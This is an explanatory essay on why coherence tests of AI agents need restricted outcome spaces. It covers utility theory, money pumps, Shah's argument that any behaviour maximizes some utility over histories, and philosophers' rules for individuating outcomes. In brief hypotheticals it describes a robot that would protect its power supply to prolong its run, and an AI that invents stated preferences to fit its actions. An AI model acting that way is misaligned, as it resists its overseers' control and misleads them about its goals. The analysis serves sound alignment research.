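# Why coherence tests of AI agents need restricted outcome spaces

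## Preferences, utility functions and what a coherence test checks

A coherence test gives an agent a set of choices and checks whether its answers fit one consistent set of preferences. The agent can be anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, and researchers now apply it to AI systems. If an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, the tester counts the answers as incoherent because no ranking of the three drinks produces them. In doing so, the tester assumes that the water offered against coffee is the same thing as the water offered against tea.

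Developers test AI systems in this way to learn what goals the systems pursue and whether those goals stay the same across situations. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) argues that whether an AI agent is safe depends on its goals and beliefs. Of two identical drones, one might be carrying a pizza and the other a bomb. Engineers often cannot determine a system's goals from its internal workings, so much of the evidence has to come from its behavior. Its choices in a laboratory are a guide to its choices elsewhere if it pursues the same goals everywhere, but they may be of little use if its goals vary with the situation.

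### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is something the agent has preferences about in a given test, such as a piece of fruit, a sum of money or a holiday, described at a chosen level of detail. The outcome space is the list of all outcomes that the test treats as distinct. A lottery assigns probabilities to the outcomes on that list, such as a 3/4 chance of one holiday and a 1/4 chance of another.

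An agent weakly prefers B to A when it regards B as at least as good as A. It strictly prefers B when it weakly prefers B to A but not A to B, and it is indifferent when it weakly prefers each to the other. Many economists equate preferring B to A with being disposed to choose B over A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. A tester who records only choices has direct evidence of preference in the economists' sense but must infer preference in the philosophers' sense.

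A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the numbers show only the order of preference, their averages are meaningless. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. A coin flip between the first pair has an average utility of 3, and a coin flip between the second pair has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but it raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

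Preferences over lotteries determine the relative spacing between utilities. Suppose someone ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff as holiday destinations. The tester offers her tickets that give Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and looks for the probability at which she is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that probability is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where they are 1 and 5, and both scales represent the same preferences.

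This procedure assumes that she values a ticket at its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability.

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

For her ticket the sum is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

### The four axioms and the theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern argued that preferences over lotteries should follow that formula, based on four conditions, or axioms, that refer only to preferences and not to utilities.

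An agent satisfies completeness if, for any two options, it either prefers one or finds them equally good. A person violates completeness if they have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer can violate it by comparing each pair of cars on whichever quality stands out, such as speed for the first and second cars, safety for the second and third, and beauty for the first and third.

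Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, the worst option could be death, the middle one an ordinary day, and the best an ordinary day plus ten dollars. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, a preference that would violate continuity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

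Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was. Whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. This is the axiom that people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s, and a version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of them drawn at random, with prizes in dollars:

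| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 but L3 over L4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Independence therefore requires anyone who chooses L2 over L1 to choose L4 over L3 as well. People who choose L2 and L3 often explain that going home with nothing is worse when 2,400 dollars was certain. They are in effect treating winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 dollars as a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise, but the table lists both as 0.

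Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite list of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is how the two scales for the holidays differ.

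Mathematicians call a result of this type a representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one may treat utilities as basic and derive preferences from them, or the reverse. If preferences are basic, the utility function u is a summary of them. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing u, but u need not be stored anywhere inside it.

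The theorem applies to any finite list of outcomes, so a tester has to decide which outcomes to include. It also concerns preferences at a single moment, as Ngo (2019) observed in the blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. A tester who collects choices one after another therefore has to assume that the agent's preferences don't change between questions.

### The money pump

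The theorem also doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating an axiom. Writers on AI risk have often cited it and similar theorems as if it did, and the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* says this mistake went uncorrected for more than a decade. The claim about losses needs a separate argument, usually the money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave an early version in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*.

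A trader strictly prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry. He starts with an apple. A dealer offers him a banana for the apple and a penny, then a cherry for the banana and a penny, then an apple for the cherry and a penny. The trader accepts each offer because he prefers the fruit he would get to the one he has. He ends up with an apple again but three fewer pennies, and he would lose three more each time the dealer repeated the offers.

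The argument depends on the penny, because a trader who never paid for anything would be safe. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of this style of reasoning, Gustafsson (2022) replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would make some payment, perhaps a tiny one, to get it, so the dealer can charge less if a penny is too much.

The trader has a better escape if he knows all three offers in advance. He can then foresee that once he holds the cherry, he will pay to get an apple back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with an apple and three pennies less than he started with, and he would rather keep the banana. So he stops after one trade. He has not been pumped, because he got something he prefers to what he had for the penny he paid.

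Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. The dealer announces three offers, and trading stops once the trader accepts one. The first offer is to pay a penny and keep the apple. The second is a free swap of the apple for a cherry, and the third is a free swap of the apple for a banana. The trader reasons backwards. At the third offer he would take the banana, so the second offer is a choice between a cherry and a banana, and he would take the cherry. The first offer is therefore a choice between a cherry and an apple less a penny. If he prefers the apple by more than a penny, his foresight leads him to pay, although he could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

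### What the tester has to decide

The dealer has in effect run a coherence test. Any such test has five parts: a set of options (here three fruits and some pennies), a rule for when two options are the same, a way of eliciting choices, an axiom (here transitivity), and a verdict. The choices can be real trades or answers to questions about imaginary ones, with or without the right to decline. The verdict depends on a list, drawn up in advance, of the answers that would break the axiom.

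Each of these can determine the result before the agent has answered anything. For example, if the elicitation method makes the agent pick one of two options and the tester counts the pick as a preference, completeness holds automatically. The test then cannot detect an agent that has no view on how the options compare.

The rule for which outcomes count as the same has a larger effect. The fruit trader's preferences are circular only if the apple he ends with is the same outcome as the apple he started with. Suppose the tester counts them as two outcomes, "first apple" and "last apple". His trades then show that he prefers a banana to the first apple, a cherry to a banana, and the last apple to a cherry, which is consistent with transitivity. We can assign these four outcomes utilities of 1 for the first apple, 2 for the banana, 3 for the cherry and 4 for the last apple, and value each penny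 he pays at 0.1. His position is then worth 1 at the start, 1.9 after the first trade, 2.8 after the second and 3.7 after the third, so on this description he gains from every trade.

For apples, the relabelling is probably just an evasion, since few people care which of two similar apples they hold, but that fact about people doesn't follow from any of the four axioms. Ngo notes that an agent which travels in a circle never returns to quite the same state, because it is slightly older, it has new memories, and the sun has moved. The money pump works only if the agent's preferences are coarse enough to ignore such differences. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, states one of the requirements explicitly, which is that past trades must not influence what the agent now wants. Gustafsson accepts that any alleged violation would disappear if there were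 no limit on how finely outcomes could be divided, and he proposes a limit.

The scope for such redescription depends on what counts as an outcome. A world state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, such as the trader holding an apple and seven pennies. A world history, which Levine and Ngo both call a trajectory, is the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. If outcomes are states described only by fruit and pennies, the trader has ended up in a worse state than he started in. If outcomes are histories, going round the circle and paying three pennies is one of the possible outcomes, and he may like it best.

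A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise. Suppose the dealer makes three offers whatever the agent answers, always the next fruit in the circle for a penny. The three answers can produce eight possible histories. A policy needs one answer to the first offer, two to the second (one for each possible first answer), and four to the third (one for each possible pair of earlier answers). That makes seven answers, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible policies. In a single run, the tester sees only three of a policy's seven answers.

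Even knowing all seven might not help a tester. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) claims that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. If this is right, it is unclear whether any agent can fail a coherence test.

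## How any behavior can be made to maximize some utility function

Shah's proof in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* starts from an agent's complete policy. For any history h and any action a that the agent could take next, he defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole run is the sum of these numbers over its steps. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. No agent can get a higher total in the same number of steps, so the policy maximizes this utility function.

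One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for three steps and can either twitch or stay still at each one. Its policy is to twitch at every step, regardless of what has happened so far, so the utility function assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to staying still.

| What the robot does | Number of such histories | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Twitches at all three steps | 1 | 3 |
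| Stays still once | 3 | 2 |
| Stays still twice | 3 | 1 |
| Never twitches | 1 | 0 |

The robot's actual behavior scores 3, and any deviation scores at most 2. The same method works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", or one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions. It also works for the fruit trader. Each of his 128 possible policies, including the one in which he pays three pennies to go round the circle, maximizes the utility function built from it.

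Shah adds that any other policy scores less, which is slightly too strong. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on whether a numerical reward can express every goal, assumes that preferences between policies follow from the histories the policies produce. Two policies that differ only in situations that never arise produce the same history, so they must get the same score. The trader's 128 policies produce only eight histories, with 16 policies producing each one, so his policy ties with 15 others for the highest score under its own utility function.

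Shah credits the idea to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who used it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to argue that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its user intends. They let H be the set of all histories in which the system behaves acceptably, and they reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, a system that maximizes this reward will keep its history in H. They call this a simple existence proof and warn that a developer might still be unable to learn such a function from a realistic amount of data.

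### When a deviation prolongs the run

One of that paper's co-authors, replying to Shah, pointed out a gap in the proof, which assumes that every policy runs for the same number of steps. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step one and, if it is still running after that, to twitch until step five. Following the policy earns 1 point before the run ends. If the robot stays on at step one instead, it earns 0 for that step and 1 for each of the four twitches that follow, for a total of 4. The policy therefore does not maximize the utility function built from it.

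The repair is to pay 0 on every step after a deviation. Suppose an agent first deviates at step k. It has earned k − 1 points by then and will earn no more, whereas the policy earns those k − 1 points and at least one more for its own action at step k. The policy therefore wins however long the deviation makes the run. The version with the set H already works like this, since a history that has left H stays outside it. Shah answered that he had been assuming a run without an end, in which case no deviation can lengthen it. (Later points must then count for less than earlier ones, or every total would be infinite.)

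The gap affects what kind of robot the function describes. Suppose the twitching robot has a battery that lasts three steps, but it can run for five if it spends step one charging. Under Shah's original function, twitching straight away scores 3 and charging first scores 4. A robot that maximized this function would look after its battery, and a more capable one might do a lot to protect its power supply. Shah had in mind a robot that just twitches, which the repaired function does describe, because charging at step one would reduce the robot's score to 0.

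*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a neater version. Any action that the policy might take earns 0, and any other action earns −1. No run can score above 0, so the agent gains nothing by taking extra steps. The penalties also continue after a deviation, so following the policy is best from every situation, including those the agent never reaches. Under the repaired version of Shah's function, by contrast, an agent that has already deviated gets 0 whatever it does next, so it has no incentive to follow the rest of the policy.

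Their version also covers policies that choose at random, but other policies can score just as well. A robot that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to twitch scores 0, and so does a robot that always twitches. The expected score of a random mixture is an average of the scores of its parts, so it can't be higher than the best of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which cannot be the only best policy under the kind of reward it studies.

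### Why adding chance does not help

In Shah's proof, each action leads to one definite history. He notes that without chance, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes. A tester can always produce a transitive ranking by placing the history the agent chose above the others. The continuity and independence axioms are about lotteries, so one might expect a test that includes lotteries to be harder to pass.

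The Allais choices don't violate independence if outcomes are histories that include the agent's actions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats an outcome as the sequence of actions and observations that the agent has exchanged with its environment. Two different actions then have no possible outcome in common, because the action is part of the outcome. Independence applies to lotteries that share a component, like the last column of the Allais table. If the histories include the choice of lottery, "2,400 dollars after choosing L1" and "2,400 dollars after choosing L2" are different outcomes, so the two lotteries have no component in common.

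The people who choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4 then maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which they pick L2 or L3 and 0 to every history in which they pick L1 or L4. L2 and L3 have an expected utility of 1, and L1 and L4 have an expected utility of 0, so these choices, the most famous violation of independence, no longer violate it.

Hibbard concludes that violating independence does not prevent such an agent from deciding what to do. A tester therefore cannot detect a violation from a choice between two actions. But he adds that an agent that violates continuity or independence may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as the probabilities in its world model change.

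Suppose a tester gives an agent a machine with two levers. Lever B always has the same chance of paying a prize, while lever A's chance varies. The agent strictly prefers A when A's chance is 20 percent and when it is 80 percent, but strictly prefers B when A's chance is 50 percent. If an outcome consists only of the lever and the result, no utility function fits these choices. A's expected utility at 50 percent is halfway between its values at 20 and 80 percent, so if both of those are above B's expected utility, the value at 50 percent must be too. But the agent has to learn the odds from something, perhaps a sign on the machine. If an outcome is the full history, it includes the sign, so the three choices have no outcomes in common and the agent passes the test. The tester can fail the agent only by excluding the sign from the outcome.

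### What the construction proves

The objection to coherence tests, and to arguments about AI that rely on coherence, can now be set out in full.

1. For every policy, there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes.
2. An agent is coherent if it maximizes some utility function over histories.
3. Therefore every agent is coherent, whatever its policy.
4. Some agents, such as the twitching robot, are not goal-directed.
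5. Therefore an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed.

The repaired construction proves step 1. Step 2 is a choice about what to count as an outcome, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open. Step 4 depends on the meaning of "goal-directed", which Shah deliberately leaves to intuition. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines it as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

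Someone could reject step 4 by defining "goal-directed" broadly enough to include the twitching robot. Grace, who sets out the argument in order to dispute its conclusion, blocks this move by adding the premise that not all behavior puts humanity in serious danger. A definition of goal-directedness that fits all behavior therefore gives no reason to expect danger.

People have drawn at least three conclusions from the construction, some better supported than others. The most modest is that coherence does not entail goal-directedness. This follows from the five steps, and even critics of Shah's post tend to accept it. The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but also describes what it misses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also holds that these arguments do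 not imply that advanced AI must be goal-directed, although it predicts some pressure in that direction.

A stronger conclusion, that observed behavior alone can never show an agent to be incoherent, also follows, but only if the tester accepts step 2 and puts no limit on what may distinguish two histories. Under those conditions, even a rock would pass the test. Shah makes a similar point about defining preferences by how an agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. He says this definition could be applied to a thermostat. A tester who declares in advance that the only outcomes are three fruits and some pennies has rejected step 2, and can show that the fruit trader is incoherent from three choices.

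If utility functions can range over unrestricted histories, saying that an agent maximizes one has no empirical content. The construction doesn't show this for utility functions over a restricted set of outcomes, such as fruit, so it doesn't make coherence meaningless. The theorem is also still useful as advice. In Shah's account, an agent that already has beliefs about probabilities and consistent preferences over outcomes can use it to decide how to act when it is uncertain. Shah also expects an AI system that maximizes a utility function explicitly represented inside it to be goal-directed most of the time, because anything a designer can write down explicitly must be fairly simple.

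*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it, as it is for a chess program. The utility function built from the twitching robot's policy is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what the robot will do. A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. One that modeled the whole world and picked the behavior with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate.

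Shah thought this was a reasonable account of the concept but a poor basis for an argument about danger. He wrote that many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they don't need to worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the version of the proposal that depends on who is predicting, but it is weaker against the version about the shortest program, because a program's length doesn't depend on what the predictor knows.

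### Does counterfactual behavior restore content?

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, reviewed Shah's post and called the claim that all behavior can be rationalized as expected utility maximization "wildly misleading". He argued that a coherence theorem starts from some notion of resources and outcomes, and that the claim holds for every system only if that notion is trivial, which it usually isn't for a real system. For example, an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food has limited resources, and Wentworth expects coherence theorems to make falsifiable predictions about it. He also argued that the construction works less well once someone specifies a system's counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in circumstances that don't arise. He thinks researchers can often specify this quite well.

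Shah conceded most of this. He agreed that expected utility maximization has content once we consider counterfactual behavior, and that for any particular system the extra assumptions, such as what counts as a limited resource, will often be easy and obvious. He was objecting to an abstract argument that goes from "this system is intelligent" to "this system is dangerous" without any such assumptions. Wentworth did not disagree with him on that point.

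Shah's concession about counterfactual behavior is hard to reconcile with his proof, which takes as given the agent's complete policy, including its counterfactual choices. If the construction can handle those choices, it is unclear what specifying them could add.

Suppose a biologist offers a bacterium three choices, each from a fresh start: glucose or lactose, lactose or maltose, and maltose or glucose. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and the biologist knows which one the bacterium would give, so no counterfactual information is missing. If the outcomes are the three sugars, each appears in two of the choices, and two of the eight patterns are cyclic and so violate transitivity. If the outcomes are whole histories, including which pair of sugars was on offer, there are six outcomes and each appears in only one choice, so all eight patterns are consistent with some ranking.

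The biologist has the same data in both cases. Counterfactual choices can conflict only if the same outcome appears in more than one of them, so Wentworth's point about counterfactuals depends on his point about trivial outcomes. Food is a very plausible choice of outcome for a bacterium, but the right choice is less clear for an AI system, and some of Shah's critics appeal to training pressures to settle it.

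A claim about utility can rule something out even when the outcomes are less coarse than three sugars. In reinforcement learning, where developers train an agent by giving it numerical rewards, a common restriction is that the reward for a step must be Markov, meaning that it may depend on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. The penalties of 0 and −1 that Skalse and colleagues use are Markov, so any policy that ignores the past can still be optimal under this restriction.

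A Markov reward limits which policies can be optimal together. For example, the instruction "always go in the same direction" permits always turning left and always turning right. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right must both be optimal at every junction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* explains that a policy that turns left at one junction and right at the next must then be optimal too, although it breaks the instruction. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that there are sets of acceptable behaviors, rankings of behaviors and rankings of histories that no Markov reward can capture.

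Skalse and colleagues count the excluded rankings in a very small world. An agent moves between two rooms and decides at each step which room to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, always stay put, and always switch. Each is optimal under some Markov reward, but only 12 of the 24 ways to rank them without ties fit a Markov reward. For example, no Markov reward can make "always go to room 0" and "always go to room 1" the top two. These policies differ in both rooms, and if changing both actions improves on the lower-ranked policy, then changing the action in one of the rooms must also improve on it. That single change produces "always stay put" or "always switch", so one of those would rank above the lower-ranked policy.

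## When two outcomes count as the same

Philosophers were arguing about how finely to divide outcomes decades before Shah's post, because the same difficulty affects the claim that rational people have transitive preferences. They use the term "rule of individuation" for a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. A standard example, from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), concerns a man called Maurice who is deciding how to spend a holiday.

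If the choice is between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between home and Rome he stays home, because visiting cities bores him. But between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home. (He doesn't feel like a coward when he picks Rome over the mountains, which he regards as a cultured choice.)

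His preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's, yet he can give a sensible reason for each of them. Defenders of transitivity respond that he is comparing four outcomes, not three. They count staying home as two outcomes because, although it is a quiet holiday either way, he feels like a coward only if he has turned down the mountains rather than Rome.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
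| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down the mountains | 0 |

With these utilities, Maurice gets the better outcome in all three choices, and his preferences are transitive.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you politely take the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, which we can remove by treating "the small apple, leaving the big one for my friend" and "the small apple, leaving the orange" as different outcomes. Splitting the big apple or the orange in the same way would work just as well, so the choices don't show which of the three outcomes to split.

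Distinguishing outcomes in this way can also make preferences transitive when the person has no sensible explanation for them. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen but likes it when he could buy Renault. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

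The same goes for any agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We split A into "A when the alternative is B", which goes at the top of the ranking, and "A when the alternative is C", which goes at the bottom. If an agent's choices contain many overlapping cycles, we can split every option by its alternative. Ten options make 45 pairs with two outcomes each, so this produces 90 outcomes. This is a small version of Shah's construction in which the rejected option is the only part of the history that matters.

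### Broome's argument

Broome used this result against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who held that preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. A moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational by itself but that some combinations are, such as cycles. An extreme Humean thinks that rationality allows every combination. Filipović regards standard decision theory as a precise form of the moderate view when people use it to say how one ought to choose.

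In Mamou's reconstruction, Broome's argument has seven steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems to be rational, but his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are not transitive.
3. Splitting "home" makes his preferences transitive, so he is not a counterexample to step 1.
4. If people may split outcomes however they like, any preferences can be made transitive, and transitivity rules out nothing.
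5. To prevent this, we must either forbid some splits or say that rationality sometimes requires indifference between the outcomes that a split produces.
6. A moderate Humean can do neither, because both imply that some preferences are irrational by themselves.
7. Therefore moderate Humeanism collapses into extreme Humeanism.

Broome restated the argument in a 1993 essay, "Can a Humean Be Moderate?", which he later included in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999). In the essay, he limits the conclusion to practical preferences, meaning preferences between options a person could have to choose between.

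The limitation matters because transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after the split. He prefers home-having-turned-down-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer home-having-turned-down-Rome to mountaineering. But nobody can offer him that choice, because if he stays home when mountaineering is available, he is at home having turned down mountaineering. The requirement therefore applies only to preferences that his choices can't reveal, so a tester who records only choices can't check whether he meets it.

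Philosophers have proposed several ways to limit splitting. Besides Maurice, a useful test of each is an AI agent that books flights. Suppose a user asks it to choose between a cheap morning flight and a more expensive evening flight for "Dr. Lee", and it always books the morning flight. When the same request says "Dr Lee", without the full stop, it always books the evening flight. If the outcomes are the two flights, the agent strictly prefers each to the other, which no ranking allows. If the full stop is part of the outcome, there are four outcomes and the agent's choices are consistent.

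### Differences that justify a preference

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as the same unless some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it has to affect how good the outcome is. Alternatively, a tester may distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, but rationality then requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier.

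Broome considers these two formulations essentially equivalent, and Maurice's case shows why. If cowardice is not a justifier, Maurice is irrational under both. If the tester merges the two ways of staying home, his preferences are cyclic. If she keeps them separate, rationality requires him to be indifferent between them, but his choices place one above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

Whether cowardice is a justifier is harder to say. According to Filipović, Broome thinks Maurice has a justifier if staying home really would be cowardly. Mamou thinks the same rule implies that the two ways of staying home are a single outcome. Two philosophers who have studied the rule get different answers for its standard example, so a tester can't expect to find it easy to use.

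Filipović makes the difficulty worse by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether this feeling is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying home worse. But we can't know that until we know whether Maurice is right to distinguish outcomes by such feelings. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat shouldn't. But Maurice could ask why he should follow a rule that ignores the feeling and makes him take an option he likes less.

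The flight agent seems easier to judge, since the full stop after "Dr" doesn't make a flight any better or worse for Dr Lee. But the agent may have used it to guess the traveler's country, because American writers usually include it and British writers usually don't. A tester would then have to decide whether an American has good reason to fly at a different time from a Briton.

Broome's rule also creates a problem for anyone who wants to discover what an AI system's goals are. Suppose the agent has no theory about nationality and just aims to put people with a full stop in their title on morning flights. The goal is pointless, but the agent pursues it consistently and we could predict its bookings perfectly. Broome's rule would class the agent as incoherent because the full stop doesn't justify a preference. Developers particularly want to discover strange goals like this one, but a verdict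 of incoherence could lead them to conclude that the agent has no goal.

### Asking the agent

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier finds Humeanism very attractive and looks for a limit that depends only on what the agent cares about. In a passage Mamou quotes, he suggests asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how the two relate. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were cyclic, or had noticed but didn't care, he is irrational after all.

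To check this, Dreier relies on hypothetical preferences. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and staying home after turning down Rome, but he can imagine staying home without the cowardice and say whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His four outcomes make six pairs. His choices settle three of these, and Dreier can ask him about the other three. If Maurice never answers that he is indifferent, there are eight possible sets of answers, only one of which is transitive when combined with his choices. Transitivity therefore constrains preferences again, but only for an agent that answers hypothetical questions.

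Mamou objects that a person could fail Dreier's check and still be reasonable. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she is sensitive to a historical rivalry between Italy and her own country, and going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Nothing in this story suggests that she would prefer staying home after turning down Rome to going to the mountains, as Dreier's check requires. Alanis is just like Mauricette except that she happens to have that preference. Alanis passes the check, but Mamou thinks this preference doesn't explain why her choices are reasonable.

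Mauricette fails the check because it splits the wrong outcome. Her homesickness affects Rome, so we should distinguish "Rome, having turned down home" from "Rome, having turned down the mountains". Her ranking from best to worst is then "Rome, having turned down the mountains", mountaineering, home, and "Rome, having turned down home", which is transitive. Mamou acknowledges that Dreier could handle her case by asking about every possible split, but this takes many more questions. If each of ten options is split by which of the other nine was turned down, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, and the agent could face only 45 of those pairs as real choices.

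Filipović thinks the main problem is that Herb can also pass. Herb would plausibly prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and we can give him whatever other hypothetical preferences he needs. His actual choices still form the same cycle, and Filipović doesn't see why the extra preferences should make them rational.

Dreier's method can at least reveal a contradiction in the flight agent. A tester could ask it whether the full stop makes either flight better or worse. If the agent says no, its answer conflicts with its bookings, because it prefers the morning flight with the full stop and the evening flight without it. But an AI system may book flights by one process and answer questions about its preferences by another. It could then fail the check while booking consistently, or pass by inventing preferences that fit its bookings.

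### Listing whatever is relevant

Mamou's own reply, in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Anyone who describes a decision problem assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about, an assumption Mamou calls the relevance claim. For example, a textbook writer who describes bets on the color of a ball purely in terms of money assumes that the gambler doesn't also enjoy some colors more than others.

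The relevance claim implies that Maurice can't use both descriptions of his holiday. He is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, because his preferences are then intransitive. If he also cares about what he turned down, the list needs a fourth outcome and he is rational. We can use decision theory to assess his preferences once we have the list, but not to determine which list is right. Mamou therefore rejects step 6 of Broome's argument. Moderate Humeanism is a view about preferences over given outcomes, so a moderate Humean can accept limits on splitting outcomes that come from another theory. Mamou proposes a theory of representation to supply them.

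Mamou argues that we need this separation to identify mistakes. If we used the same theory to describe the outcomes and to judge the preferences, we could always blame an inconsistency on the description. His example is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a program that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters describe the same programs by the number who will die, most people prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent only if people care only about how many live and die, and if being saved is the same as not dying.

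A different version of decision theory, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, might seem to avoid the problem, because in it we can evaluate "home" at any level of detail. The desirability of a broad outcome is the average of the desirabilities of the finer outcomes it contains, weighted by their probabilities. If H means staying home and C means looking like a coward, then

Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C | H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C | H)

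If Maurice has an even chance of looking like a coward, the utilities in his table make home worth 0 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. That puts home between Rome and mountaineering, so the three holidays form a transitive ranking. But once Maurice learns the alternative, the probability of looking like a coward becomes 0 or 1, home is worth 3 or 0, and he makes the same three choices as before. The formula connects the two descriptions but doesn't determine which one Maurice should use. Mamou adds that an agent who always wanted to know exactly what an offer included would be weird but not irrational.

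Filipović accepts that the relevance claim stops people from switching descriptions to excuse themselves. But Herb cares a lot about whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen, so his list would contain four outcomes from the start. The flight agent's list would include the full stop if the full stop affects its preferences. A theory of representation might exclude such features, but the restriction would then come entirely from that theory, which Mamou hasn't yet supplied.

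### Too permissive or unjustified

Filipović thinks every limit on splitting will have one of these problems. If the agent's interests determine which outcomes are different, the limit is too permissive, because the agent also ranks outcomes by those interests. When an option appears in two places in its ranking, the agent will usually have some reason to count it as two outcomes.

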